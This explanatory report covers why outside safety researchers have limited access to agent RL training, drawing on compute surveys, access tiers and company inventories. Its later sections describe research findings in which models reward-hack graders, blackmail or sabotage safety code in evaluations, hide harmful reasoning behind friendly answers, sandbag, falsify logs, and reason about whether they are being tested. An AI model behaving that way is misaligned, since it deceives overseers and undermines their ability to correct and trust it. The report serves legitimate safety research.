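# Who can study trained AI agents: the research access gap between outside safety researchers and AI developers

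## What it takes to train an agent, and who can do it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model issues an action, such as a shell command or a web search, reads the result and issues another, until it signals that the task is finished. Companies sell agents that repair software, browse the web and write research reports, and safety researchers study how these agents behave when nobody checks each step. Many of them work outside the companies that train the strongest models, at universities, non-profits and government institutes. They can use an ordinary account to run a trained model in a loop and study the resulting agent. But the training that teaches a model to work this way happens on the developer's machines, and outsiders can rarely run it or even watch it.

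How much outside safety researchers lose by this depends on what training does to an agent and which of the resources needed for training they can obtain.

### One task, two agents

To make a prompted agent, someone writes code around an existing model. This code, called the scaffold or harness, supplies instructions, tools and memory, and runs the loop that calls the model repeatedly. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, don't change. To make a lab-trained agent, the developer changes the weights through reinforcement learning (RL). The developer lets the model attempt long tasks with tools, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

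Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, took a single model from one condition to the other. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug, reported in a public Python project. The agent gets the text of the report and a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the project's code from before the fix. It can run shell commands, search and open files, replace a range of lines, and submit a patch. A suite of tests then checks whether the patch works.

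The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. As a prompted agent, it solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of such issues, mainly because it kept writing badly formatted commands. A researcher who can only prompt might reword the instructions, simplify the tools or add a retry after each error. Golubev and colleagues trained the model instead. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts whose patches passed, and trained it to imitate those attempts, leaving out the turns with formatting errors. This raised its score to about 20%. More than 100 rounds of RL then raised it to 39%. The agent used the same kind of loop and the same tools, so the gain came from changes to the weights. It also took more steps per task and more often ended by submitting a patch.

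Given ten tries at each problem, the untrained model solved 31% of them at least once. A good part of RL's effect was therefore to make the model reliably solve problems it could already solve sometimes.

A lab-trained agent still has a scaffold. *LEGO-RL* (2026), for example, describes a training system that runs an unmodified coding harness inside a sandbox and records every call the harness makes to the model. An outsider who puts a recent commercial model into a home-made loop has built a prompted agent, but the developer may already have trained that model to act as an agent. If so, the outsider is studying the result of agent training without having seen the training.

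Developers used to rely more on the scaffold. In an early 2025 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin of OpenAI said his start-up had built agents as a graph of operations, with a language model at some of the nodes and the order of steps set by a human. He said this produced a prototype quickly, but it soon failed in real use because nobody could foresee every branch and the models had never been trained on the decisions they faced at the nodes. OpenAI trained its own research agent end to end with RL on browsing and reasoning tasks, according to its *introducing deep research*. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) similarly reports that fixed pipelines in coding adapt poorly when a job needs several rounds of changes, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes running RL inside the scaffold so that training improves the whole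 workflow together. Tobin's colleague Isa Fulford still thought hand-built workflows made sense for predictable jobs, and how far prompted agents are fading is a separate question.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL step begins with a batch of environments, each a task with its files, tools and rules. The current model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one. A grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward. The training code then adjusts the weights slightly, and the next step starts with the updated model. In the early stage of their run, Golubev and colleagues drew 300 problems per round and made ten rollouts of each, for a total of 3,000 attempts to fix code per round. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 and any other earned 0, minus a penalty for attempts that ran too long.

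A reward of 1 means little alone. On an easy task every rollout earns it. The usual remedy is to compare each rollout with the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in that rollout if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative. *DeepSeekMath* introduced this method, which is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO doesn't need the second model that older methods train to estimate how well an attempt is going.

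Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The first rollout lies 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, which comes to 0.433. So:

- for the rollout that passed, A = 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73
- for each of the three that failed, A = −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four in the sum above gives 1.5 and −0.5. The recipe in *MLToolBench* (2026) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. The signs are the same in every version.

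Suppose the rollout with reward 1 never fixed the bug but instead exploited a flaw in the grader, for instance by copying the real fix from the project's later history. Its reward is still 1 and its advantage still 1.73, because the formula uses nothing about the rollout except its reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that grading by tests assumes the tests are perfect and cannot distinguish between two attempts with the same outcome. An honest attempt that came within one line of a correct patch gets −0.58, the same as an attempt that achieved nothing. In the setup that Golubev and colleagues describe, the single advantage applies to every token the model wrote in the rollout, so training makes both the exploit and any reasoning that led to it more probable.

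The formula also gives rare successes a large advantage. When one rollout in a group of G succeeds, its advantage is the square root of G − 1, or 3.0 in a group of ten. If the exploit spreads until eight rollouts in ten use it, each of the eight gets only 0.5, while the two that still try honestly and fail get −2.0. Once all ten use it, every reward is equal and every advantage is zero, so training on the task no longer changes the model and can't undo the exploit. A single successful exploit isn't enough to establish the behaviour, because each update is small and the model has to find the exploit again. An honest solution in the same group would get the same advantage, but on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly, there are few such solutions to reinforce.

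Training teams therefore protect their graders. *LEGO-RL* hides the repository's history while the agent works and enforces the network restrictions through a process the agent cannot modify.

Groups in which every rollout fails are a different problem, because they provide no training signal. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that if each rollout passes with probability q, the G rollouts in a group all pass or all fail with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, that is 43% at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05. They address this with partial credit. A rollout that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, but the score drops to zero if the patch breaks anything that worked before. Partial credit helps only if the model can already do part of the task.

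### The ingredients and their owners

A training run first needs a strong starting model. Golubev and colleagues had to teach theirs to format its commands before RL was worth trying. Developers keep the weights of the strongest closed models to themselves, but outsiders can start from open-weight models, some of which are very large. Mehta and colleagues used Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

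Environments are harder to get than the amount of public code would suggest. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that the public collection SWE-rebench began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Golubev and colleagues then removed about two thirds of those tasks for their own work, including every task whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 repetitions. Filtering public code works for Python bugs on GitHub, but somebody has to build environments for office software, shopping sites and professional work by hand. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that do so, most of them under exclusive contracts with AI developers. They write that a cloned website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would total millions of dollars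 for that one kind of environment. Much of their account is informed estimate. A few suppliers, such as Prime Intellect, publish their environments openly.

Graders come from the same market, in which doctors, lawyers and financiers hired through contracting firms write tasks, model solutions and scoring rubrics for developers. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, one of the larger suppliers, so they could train a model on 1,700 expert-written tasks with graders hidden from the agent. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. For example, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which consists of requests for new features in existing projects. The result promotes the company's own product, and each score after training comes from a single run. Still, it suggests that a small set of good environments can improve an agent in ways that a much larger set of scraped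 ones might not, and outsiders do not have that small set.

Every rollout also needs its own sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that provides them at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of the system, on about 160 machines, serves around 3 million a day and has held some 380,000 at once. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports training agents with small models on one machine with eight graphics processors, using 128 sandboxes at a time. A university group might manage that scale, but DeepSeek's largest single jobs can request 250 times as many sandboxes.

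The hardware must both generate the rollouts and update the weights, either on separate sets of processors or on the same set in turn. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured energy use in the development of the open Olmo 3 models, found that generation takes most of the time and energy. An agent that reads files and runs commands for a hundred steps writes a lot of text, and nearly all of it is used for only one update. Mehta and colleagues used 64 H200 processors for about 13,800 rollouts, even though they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original trillion weights fixed.

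Software is the least scarce of the things needed to train an agent. Mehta and colleagues built their whole training system from open-source parts, and the formula above is public. People who can keep such a system running are scarcer. The DeepSeek report covers only the sandbox platform, and it lists more than a hundred names.

### A ladder of access

Few outsiders will ever have all of this, but access comes in degrees. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having information about how it was developed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box. A finer scale is more useful for research on agents,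 with levels ordered by the question each one first lets researchers answer.

| What the researcher has | Question it first makes answerable |
|---|---|
| Prompting through an API (a programming interface to the developer's servers) | What does the finished agent do in a given situation, and how often? |
| Token probabilities | How likely was an output that the model did not produce this time? |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How does behaviour shift after further training on data of the researcher's choosing? |
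| Weights | What goes on inside the model during a behaviour, and does altering it alter the behaviour? |
| Weights with the training recipe | Which part of the training produced the behaviour? |
| Intermediate checkpoints and environments | When did the behaviour appear, and which tasks and graders rewarded it? |
| The developer's own run | Is it happening in the model now in training, and does changing the run stop it? |

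Most outside researchers work with access near the lowest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of current third-party evaluations. With it, a researcher can learn a fair amount by varying the situation, repeating it a thousand times and counting how often the agent behaves a certain way. Rare behaviour is harder to study, because an action that the agent takes once in ten thousand rollouts will probably not turn up in a thousand. Token probabilities help because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they let evaluators estimate a distribution directly instead of sampling it. They help less for agents than for multiple-choice answers, because each probability applies to one particular string of text and a command that cheats can be written in a great many ways.

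With hosted fine-tuning, the researcher supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers. Some services now rent out RL in the same way. Hosted training is the lowest level of access at which researchers can experiment with training. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that a project on how models respond to fine-tuning could not happen without a practical way to fine-tune. Access to the weights also lets researchers examine the model's internals. With the weights, they can run RL of any design, as Golubev and colleagues did.

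Researchers cannot tell from a model's weights how it was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had had no such training, which made the explanation worthless. Small details of a training recipe can also matter. Mehta and colleagues excluded from the update any rollout that a length limit had cut off. Golubev and colleagues warn against doing this carelessly. In their setting, the overlong rollouts were often ones in which the agent had got stuck repeating itself, and without those examples training never penalises the habit, which may then grow. A researcher who saw an agent looping and had only its weights could not tell whether excluding such rollouts or something else had caused it.

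Some developers do publish their recipes and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes with its RL method and roughly 100,000 training prompts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) follows earlier fully open releases, including Olmo 3, in providing checkpoints from every major stage up to and including RL, along with code and data mixtures. Outsiders can use these checkpoints to test whether a trait was present before RL began. However, one checkpoint per stage is not enough to determine when during the RL run a trait emerged, or which environment rewarded it. Instella-MoE also has only 16 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Kimi K2.7 Code, so behaviour that depends on great capability may never appear in it.

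The levels of access need not come in order. Charnock and colleagues correctly list sampling from intermediate checkpoints under black-box access, because a developer could let outsiders query old versions of a model without releasing the weights. Their white-box methods, the deepest access they propose, cover internal activity, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom objective, but not the environments and graders of the RL run. That scope is reasonable for evaluating dangerous capabilities in a finished model, but a researcher who wants to know why an agent learned to cheat needs the environments and graders. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines full access more broadly, as weights, checkpoints, configuration, training data and the pipeline that produced the model, and names the model's owner, examining its own system, as the typical holder.

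Researchers on the top rung can also intervene in training. Midway through their training run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that generates rollouts, which switched on filters that discard unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell after another five to ten rounds. The team traced the fall to the filters and went back to unfiltered sampling, and performance recovered. They could do this because they had the settings and scores from every stage and could change the run while it was going. Someone with only the final weights would have had little chance of discovering any of this.

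## Surveys of computing power and model access

The available surveys don't show how many outside safety researchers could carry out and repair their own training run, as Golubev and colleagues did. They sample academics in AI or language processing generally, and mostly count graphics processors (GPUs). The evidence on model access consists of an analysis of 66 papers, twelve interviews and a few inventories of what companies offer.

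### Four GPUs at a time

Allen and Taufer (2026) write in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that a typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% have no budget for cloud computing. Both numbers come from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far academics can get in training models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues circulated the questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. When asked which GPUs they could use for a single project and for how long, they typically answered four GPUs for days at a time. The better-off had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

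Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only 50 people, so even with a random sample, the 85% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The respondents volunteered, and it's hard to tell whether that raised or lowered the figure. Frustrated researchers have more reason to fill in a survey, but people at colleges with no computing cluster may never have seen it. Respondents ranged from a professor whose college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer to a Swiss researcher who expected a national pool of 10,000 H100s, the newest data-center chip at the time.

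A researcher with no cloud budget may still have decent hardware, because most respondents used machines that their universities own. Owning is also cheaper. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of data-center chip, costs under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The survey question covered only rented machines, so the cloud figure also doesn't measure funding for calls to commercial models, which researchers who study prompted agents need.

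Two studies of published papers also found typical computing power equivalent to about four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024, including industry papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median set-up's peak speed rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly that of four A100 GPUs. Most of that growth came from newer chips and from machines with three to eight of them. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

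Papers are an unreliable source, though. Only about one in six of those that Hao and colleagues examined stated how many GPUs the work used. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, recruiting them through university mailing lists and social media with a $20 gift card. For 140 papers, they could compare the author's answer with the published number. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases, often for unpublished experiments, and fewer in 15%.

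Chen and colleagues could extract both the type and the number of GPUs from 38.5% of the papers they surveyed. They list language-model agents among the topics with the most powerful hardware, but this doesn't show that agent researchers in general are well equipped. The ranking covers agent papers that used local hardware and probably omits many studies of prompted agents, because a team that only calls a commercial model over the internet has no GPUs to report.

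Four or even eight GPUs are enough for only the smallest experiments in agent training. The eight used in *SWE-MiniSandbox* were enough only for small models. To repeat the run by Mehta and colleagues, a typical respondent would need sixteen times as many GPUs as they have, and better ones.

### Industry and academia

For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues polled members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language processing, by mass mailing and on Twitter over 17 days in July 2021. Of the 312 respondents, 229 said how many GPUs they had. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each and together held 86% of all the GPUs in the survey.

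Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more computing power than academia, and they attributed the imbalance to a few extreme cases. They also warned that the sample does not represent the field. Only a quarter of the respondents worked in industry, some at small firms. The comparison between large companies and academic group leaders gave a p-value of 0.08, which is well above the strict threshold they had set but does not show that the two groups were equal.

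Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found a different result for the same year in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with an author from industry reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams, and around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic ones. A few outliers are unlikely to explain a share that large. The two studies sampled different communities, but they also used different units, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues counted GPUs, treating an old gaming card the same as a new data-center chip, while Besiroglu and colleagues measured speed. Hao and colleagues later applied both units to one set of papers. They found an inconsistent pattern in GPU counts and a clearer one in operations per second, where industry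 dominated the upper range.

The gap is widest in training new models. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine-learning models, focusing on the top quarter by computing power in each period. Academic labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. For 2024, Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and that the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. These counts exclude anyone who further trains an open-weight model, which is how most outsiders would study agent training.

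Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in reported GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations, and that hardware explained almost none of the variation between papers. This is good evidence that researchers with modest hardware can write influential papers, but it doesn't show what they would have studied with better hardware, because projects that nobody could run produce no papers to cite. Lee and colleagues asked about such projects directly, and 57% of respondents said that in the past year a lack of computing power had stopped them from running an experiment important to their work.

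### Staff, environments and public computing time

The number of GPUs a group has is a poor measure of its ability to train an agent. Khandelwal and colleagues published all 19 of their survey questions, which cover chips, memory, network connections, cloud budgets and the largest model the respondent had trained. None of the questions are about environments, graders or engineers. A group could give the highest answer to every question and still have no realistic tasks on which to train an agent.

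The median project in the author survey by Hao and colleagues had four contributors and took 123 days, and the typical paper used four GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster is a separate discipline with dedicated staff, whereas individuals or small teams do most PhD research in machine learning.

These surveys also miss many outside safety researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues invited only academics, which leaves out researchers at non-profits and government institutes, some of which may have far more money for computing than a PhD student. None of the surveys reports separate results for people who work on agent safety.

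Public computing could fill part of the gap. The main American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers access to computing, data and models contributed by agencies and companies. Allen and Taufer write that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The same count appears in a San Diego Supercomputer Center press release, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), which announces a $35 million award to the center to run NAIRR's permanent operations. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the program, says it has reached over 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students". An earlier NSF announcement put the number at over 400 research teams.

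The totals probably differ because they use different units and dates. None includes processor hours, so a class that borrowed a dataset may count the same as a group that trained a model for a month. The totals also aren't broken down by topic, so the number of teams that studied AI safety, let alone trained an agent, is unknown. NSF's examples of fields that have benefited range from agriculture and drug discovery to cybersecurity and education.

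Allen and Taufer add that R1 universities, the most research-intensive American institutions, accounted for about 71% of users and three quarters of computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023. This period ended before the NAIRR pilot began, so the figures describe its predecessors, but they suggest that public computing has tended to go to the institutions that already had the most.

### Which research needs which access

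More hardware would not help a researcher who needs to study a model that only its developer can inspect. Bucknall and Trager, whose list of access types appeared earlier, also studied what access safety researchers had used. In April 2023 they collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited those. They sorted the resulting 66 papers by field and by how the researchers had obtained their models.

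| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Mixed | Access the work relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models follow people's preferences | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning of all kinds, families of related models |
| Evaluation: measuring capabilities and safety | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Sampling, families of related models, sometimes fine-tuning |
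| Interpretability: explaining a model's inner workings | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Reading and changing weights and internal activity |
| Robustness: withstanding attacks and unfamiliar inputs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, which APIs at the time allowed only in limited forms. Similarly, researchers evaluating what a finished agent does can learn a lot by sampling its outputs, but those studying how training produced that behavior need the same kinds of access as the alignment papers.

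Because the search began with papers from AI companies and similar groups, it overstates how common internal access is in the field as a whole. The difference between private and academic papers is more reliable. Of the 37 papers from private organisations, 26 studied a model the organisation had built itself, compared with one of the 18 academic papers.

Bucknall and Trager then interviewed twelve researchers, mostly for about half an hour each. Eight worked mainly in academia, two of them on sabbatical at companies. Seven of those eight said access was a deciding factor in which projects they pursued. One researcher had wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but could not because OpenAI's API offered only the first. The fine-tuning service was also opaque, and the researcher, who suspected that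 it trained only a small part of the model, chose a matching method for a second model based on that guess.

Seven of the interviews covered abilities that appear only in the largest models. One researcher wanted to know how a model keeps track of an instruction such as "let X denote sunflowers". GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models available then struggled, so there was little of the mechanism to examine in them. This obstacle is smaller than it was in 2023 because outsiders can now download models with a trillion parameters, but few of the respondents with four GPUs could run one.

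The evaluators were the least constrained. Several interviewees thought people who could only send prompts and read answers still had plenty of useful work to do. They complained about the cost of collecting enough answers for statistical significance.

The accounts of these twelve hand-picked people show how limited access stops a project, which a count of papers can't show, but they don't establish how widespread any of these frustrations are. The study also predates most agent training. Its list of access types includes RL fine-tuning, which the paper describes mainly as using human or AI feedback on a model's answers, but has no separate entry for environments or graders. Researchers had little reason to ask for them in early 2023.

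### What companies offer

Two inventories record what developers have done for outside researchers. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the first, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, in 2024. It reviews what each company has done and lists the forms of access that would help most, including early access to new models, fine-tuning, access to models' internal activity, and access to versions trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

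OpenAI did best on model access. It sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o, let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and showed GPT-4 to a few safety researchers before release. Google DeepMind released the weights of its smaller Gemma models and tools for interpreting them, and Meta released its Llama weights. Anthropic gave some researchers free use of its API. The list has "Nothing" for Microsoft and xAI.

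The second inventory is part of a 2025 assessment of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. MATS, which appears in several of the inventory's entries, is a research training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors.

| Company | Deepest access listed | Credits, mentoring and funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one outside researcher | $1,000 in API credits, sometimes more; a fellows programme; many MATS mentors; a 2024 fund for outside evaluations |
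| OpenAI | A public service for RL fine-tuning | Up to $1,000 in API credits; one MATS mentor; $10 million in grants in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of Gemma 3, not a frontier model | Many MATS mentors |
| Meta | Weights of its frontier model | None found |
| DeepSeek | Weights of its frontier model | None found |
| Zhipu AI | Weights of its frontier model | None found |
| xAI | Weights of Grok-1, not a frontier model | None found |

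The institute found no other support from the companies that released the weights of their best models. The companies that kept those weights closed, except xAI, provided credits or mentors. A researcher who wants to train an agent gets more from the companies that released weights, if someone else pays for the hardware. The entries describe the companies' models as of 2025, and a company that released the weights of one frontier model may keep the next one closed.

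Anthropic's entry is based on one person, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The institute describes his access as recent, but the 2024 list already includes an exception for "Ryan", so the two inventories probably record the same arrangement. It shows that a developer can give an outsider an employee's level of access. Neither inventory covers how he was chosen or what he was free to publish, and researchers without such an invitation have no programme to apply to.

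The credits are open to more people, but they are small. If one long agent rollout costs a dollar, a $1,000 grant pays for a thousand rollouts, enough to measure a common behaviour but not a rare one. Kourabi and Patel report a price of $20,000 for one cloned website used as an RL environment, which is twenty times that grant. Neither inventory lists a developer that had given outside researchers access to the environments or graders from its own training runs.

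## Studies from inside the developers' training runs

Most of what the public knows about how a frontier agent changes during training comes from studies that its developer ran or joined. Three of these studies are detailed enough to compare. In one, Anthropic trained a model in its own coding environments until the model cheated, then tested what else had changed. OpenAI produced the other two with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Both studies used checkpoints of the model that became o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

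### Training a model that cheats

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves badly in other ways. There was reason to suspect this because earlier researchers had fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Those earlier models had imitated bad code collected for the purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to know whether emergent misalignment could also arise through RL in environments that a company really uses, when a model learns to reward hack, or exploit a flaw in the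 grader.

The researchers started from a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. They gave it knowledge of a few ways to make tests pass without a working solution. In one version, they did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented articles, blog posts and similar texts so that it learns the facts they contain. In the other, they described the tricks in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. They then ran RL in some of Anthropic's production coding environments that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to use them on nearly every task.

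Six evaluations measured what else the model had learned. Jose and Stastny describe two of these, which they adapted for their own work. In one, the model learns that a system able to detect misaligned thoughts is about to go into service, and it finds information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the launch. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could fabricate the violation. The remaining four included plain questions about the model's goals and AI safety research that the model could sabotage.

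Scores on all the evaluations rose when the model learned to hack during training, though nobody had rewarded it for blackmail or sabotage. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about harmful aims in private and then gave a friendly answer. When it worked on the safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After Anthropic gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-style conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent.

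Three countermeasures worked:

- Keeping the model from learning to hack also kept it from becoming misaligned.
- Safety training on a wider range of situations, including agentic ones, removed much of what chat-style training had missed.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the system prompt during RL saying that hacking is acceptable in this setting, cut misalignment by 75 to 90% even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

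The success of inoculation prompting is the most informative of these results. With it, the model exploits the same flaws and collects the same rewards as before, so the exploits alone can't explain the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the misalignment depends on how the model interprets its cheating. In their view, rewarding cheating also reinforces being the kind of system that breaks rules when the instructions forbid cheating or don't mention it, but not when the extra line makes cheating a way of following instructions.

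Outside researchers could not have done this experiment first, because it needed Anthropic's environments. They can now imitate it with substitute environments, and Jose and Stastny, among others, have reproduced the main effect on an open model.

The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary training run ends this way, because Anthropic picked environments with known flaws and told the model about the flaws. The documents could also have done harm by themselves. Jose and Stastny report that one corpus, which linked hacking to misalignment, affected the model before RL until MacDiarmid and colleagues diluted it so that only 1% of the documents described reward hacking. But the documents are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the version that used a system prompt didn't include them.

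### Watching o3 during capability training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied checkpoints from a part of o3's RL training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. Nobody had designed the run as an experiment. The researchers gave the checkpoints the same tests and read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts.

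They were following up an oddity in the released o3, which sometimes wrote, when tested for bad behaviour, that the situation looked like a test of alignment. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), from an earlier OpenAI project with Apollo, found that the model acted deceptively more often when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted them.

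During capability training, the model became more likely to say it was in an alignment test when it was in one. The share of attempts in which it said this rose from 2% to 20.6% across the checkpoints, although the run contained no alignment environments. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to call every test an alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that awareness of alignment tests is part of a wider habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model that considers whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it guesses wrong or does not believe it is in an evaluation. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests.

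In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't just touching on more subjects because they thought for longer. According to a footnote in OpenAI's version of the post, the model's ability to tell real transcripts from test transcripts when asked did not improve significantly over this period, so it seems to have become more inclined to use an ability it already had.

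The growth in talk of evaluation also depended on the model's incentives. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model answers questions after learning that a score above some threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a reversed version, in which a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Talk of evaluation increased significantly over training only in the original version.

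As training went on, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" appeared more often in the model's reasoning and increasingly referred to whatever was judging the model from outside the scenario. Finding these terms took extensive manual reading. An outsider who searched a finished model's reasoning for "grader" would have missed them, and outsiders usually can't see that reasoning anyway, because OpenAI hides o3's full chain of thought.

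Safety training came between the last checkpoint of the capability run and the o3 that OpenAI released, so comparing the two shows what changed over that stage. In Log Falsification, where the prompt pushes the model hard towards a goal it can reach only by falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In Sandbagging QA, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Impossible Coding Task, where the agent can succeed only by falsely claiming to have finished, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

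The effect of safety training on the same habit thus varied across the three tests, and an average would have hidden this. Even in Log Falsification, where the result was good, the model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to act honestly in that kind of scenario and stop writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

More metagaming did not always bring more misconduct. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the model reasoned about oversight more as the run went on, but its rate of misaligned action ended close to where it began. Metagaming also appears to be rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic.

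### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts, and it can also try to please the grader without writing anything about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore measured the influence on behaviour directly. They changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The more it did, the more reward-seeking they considered the model. Reward-seeking is broader than reward hacking, because a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour scores well.

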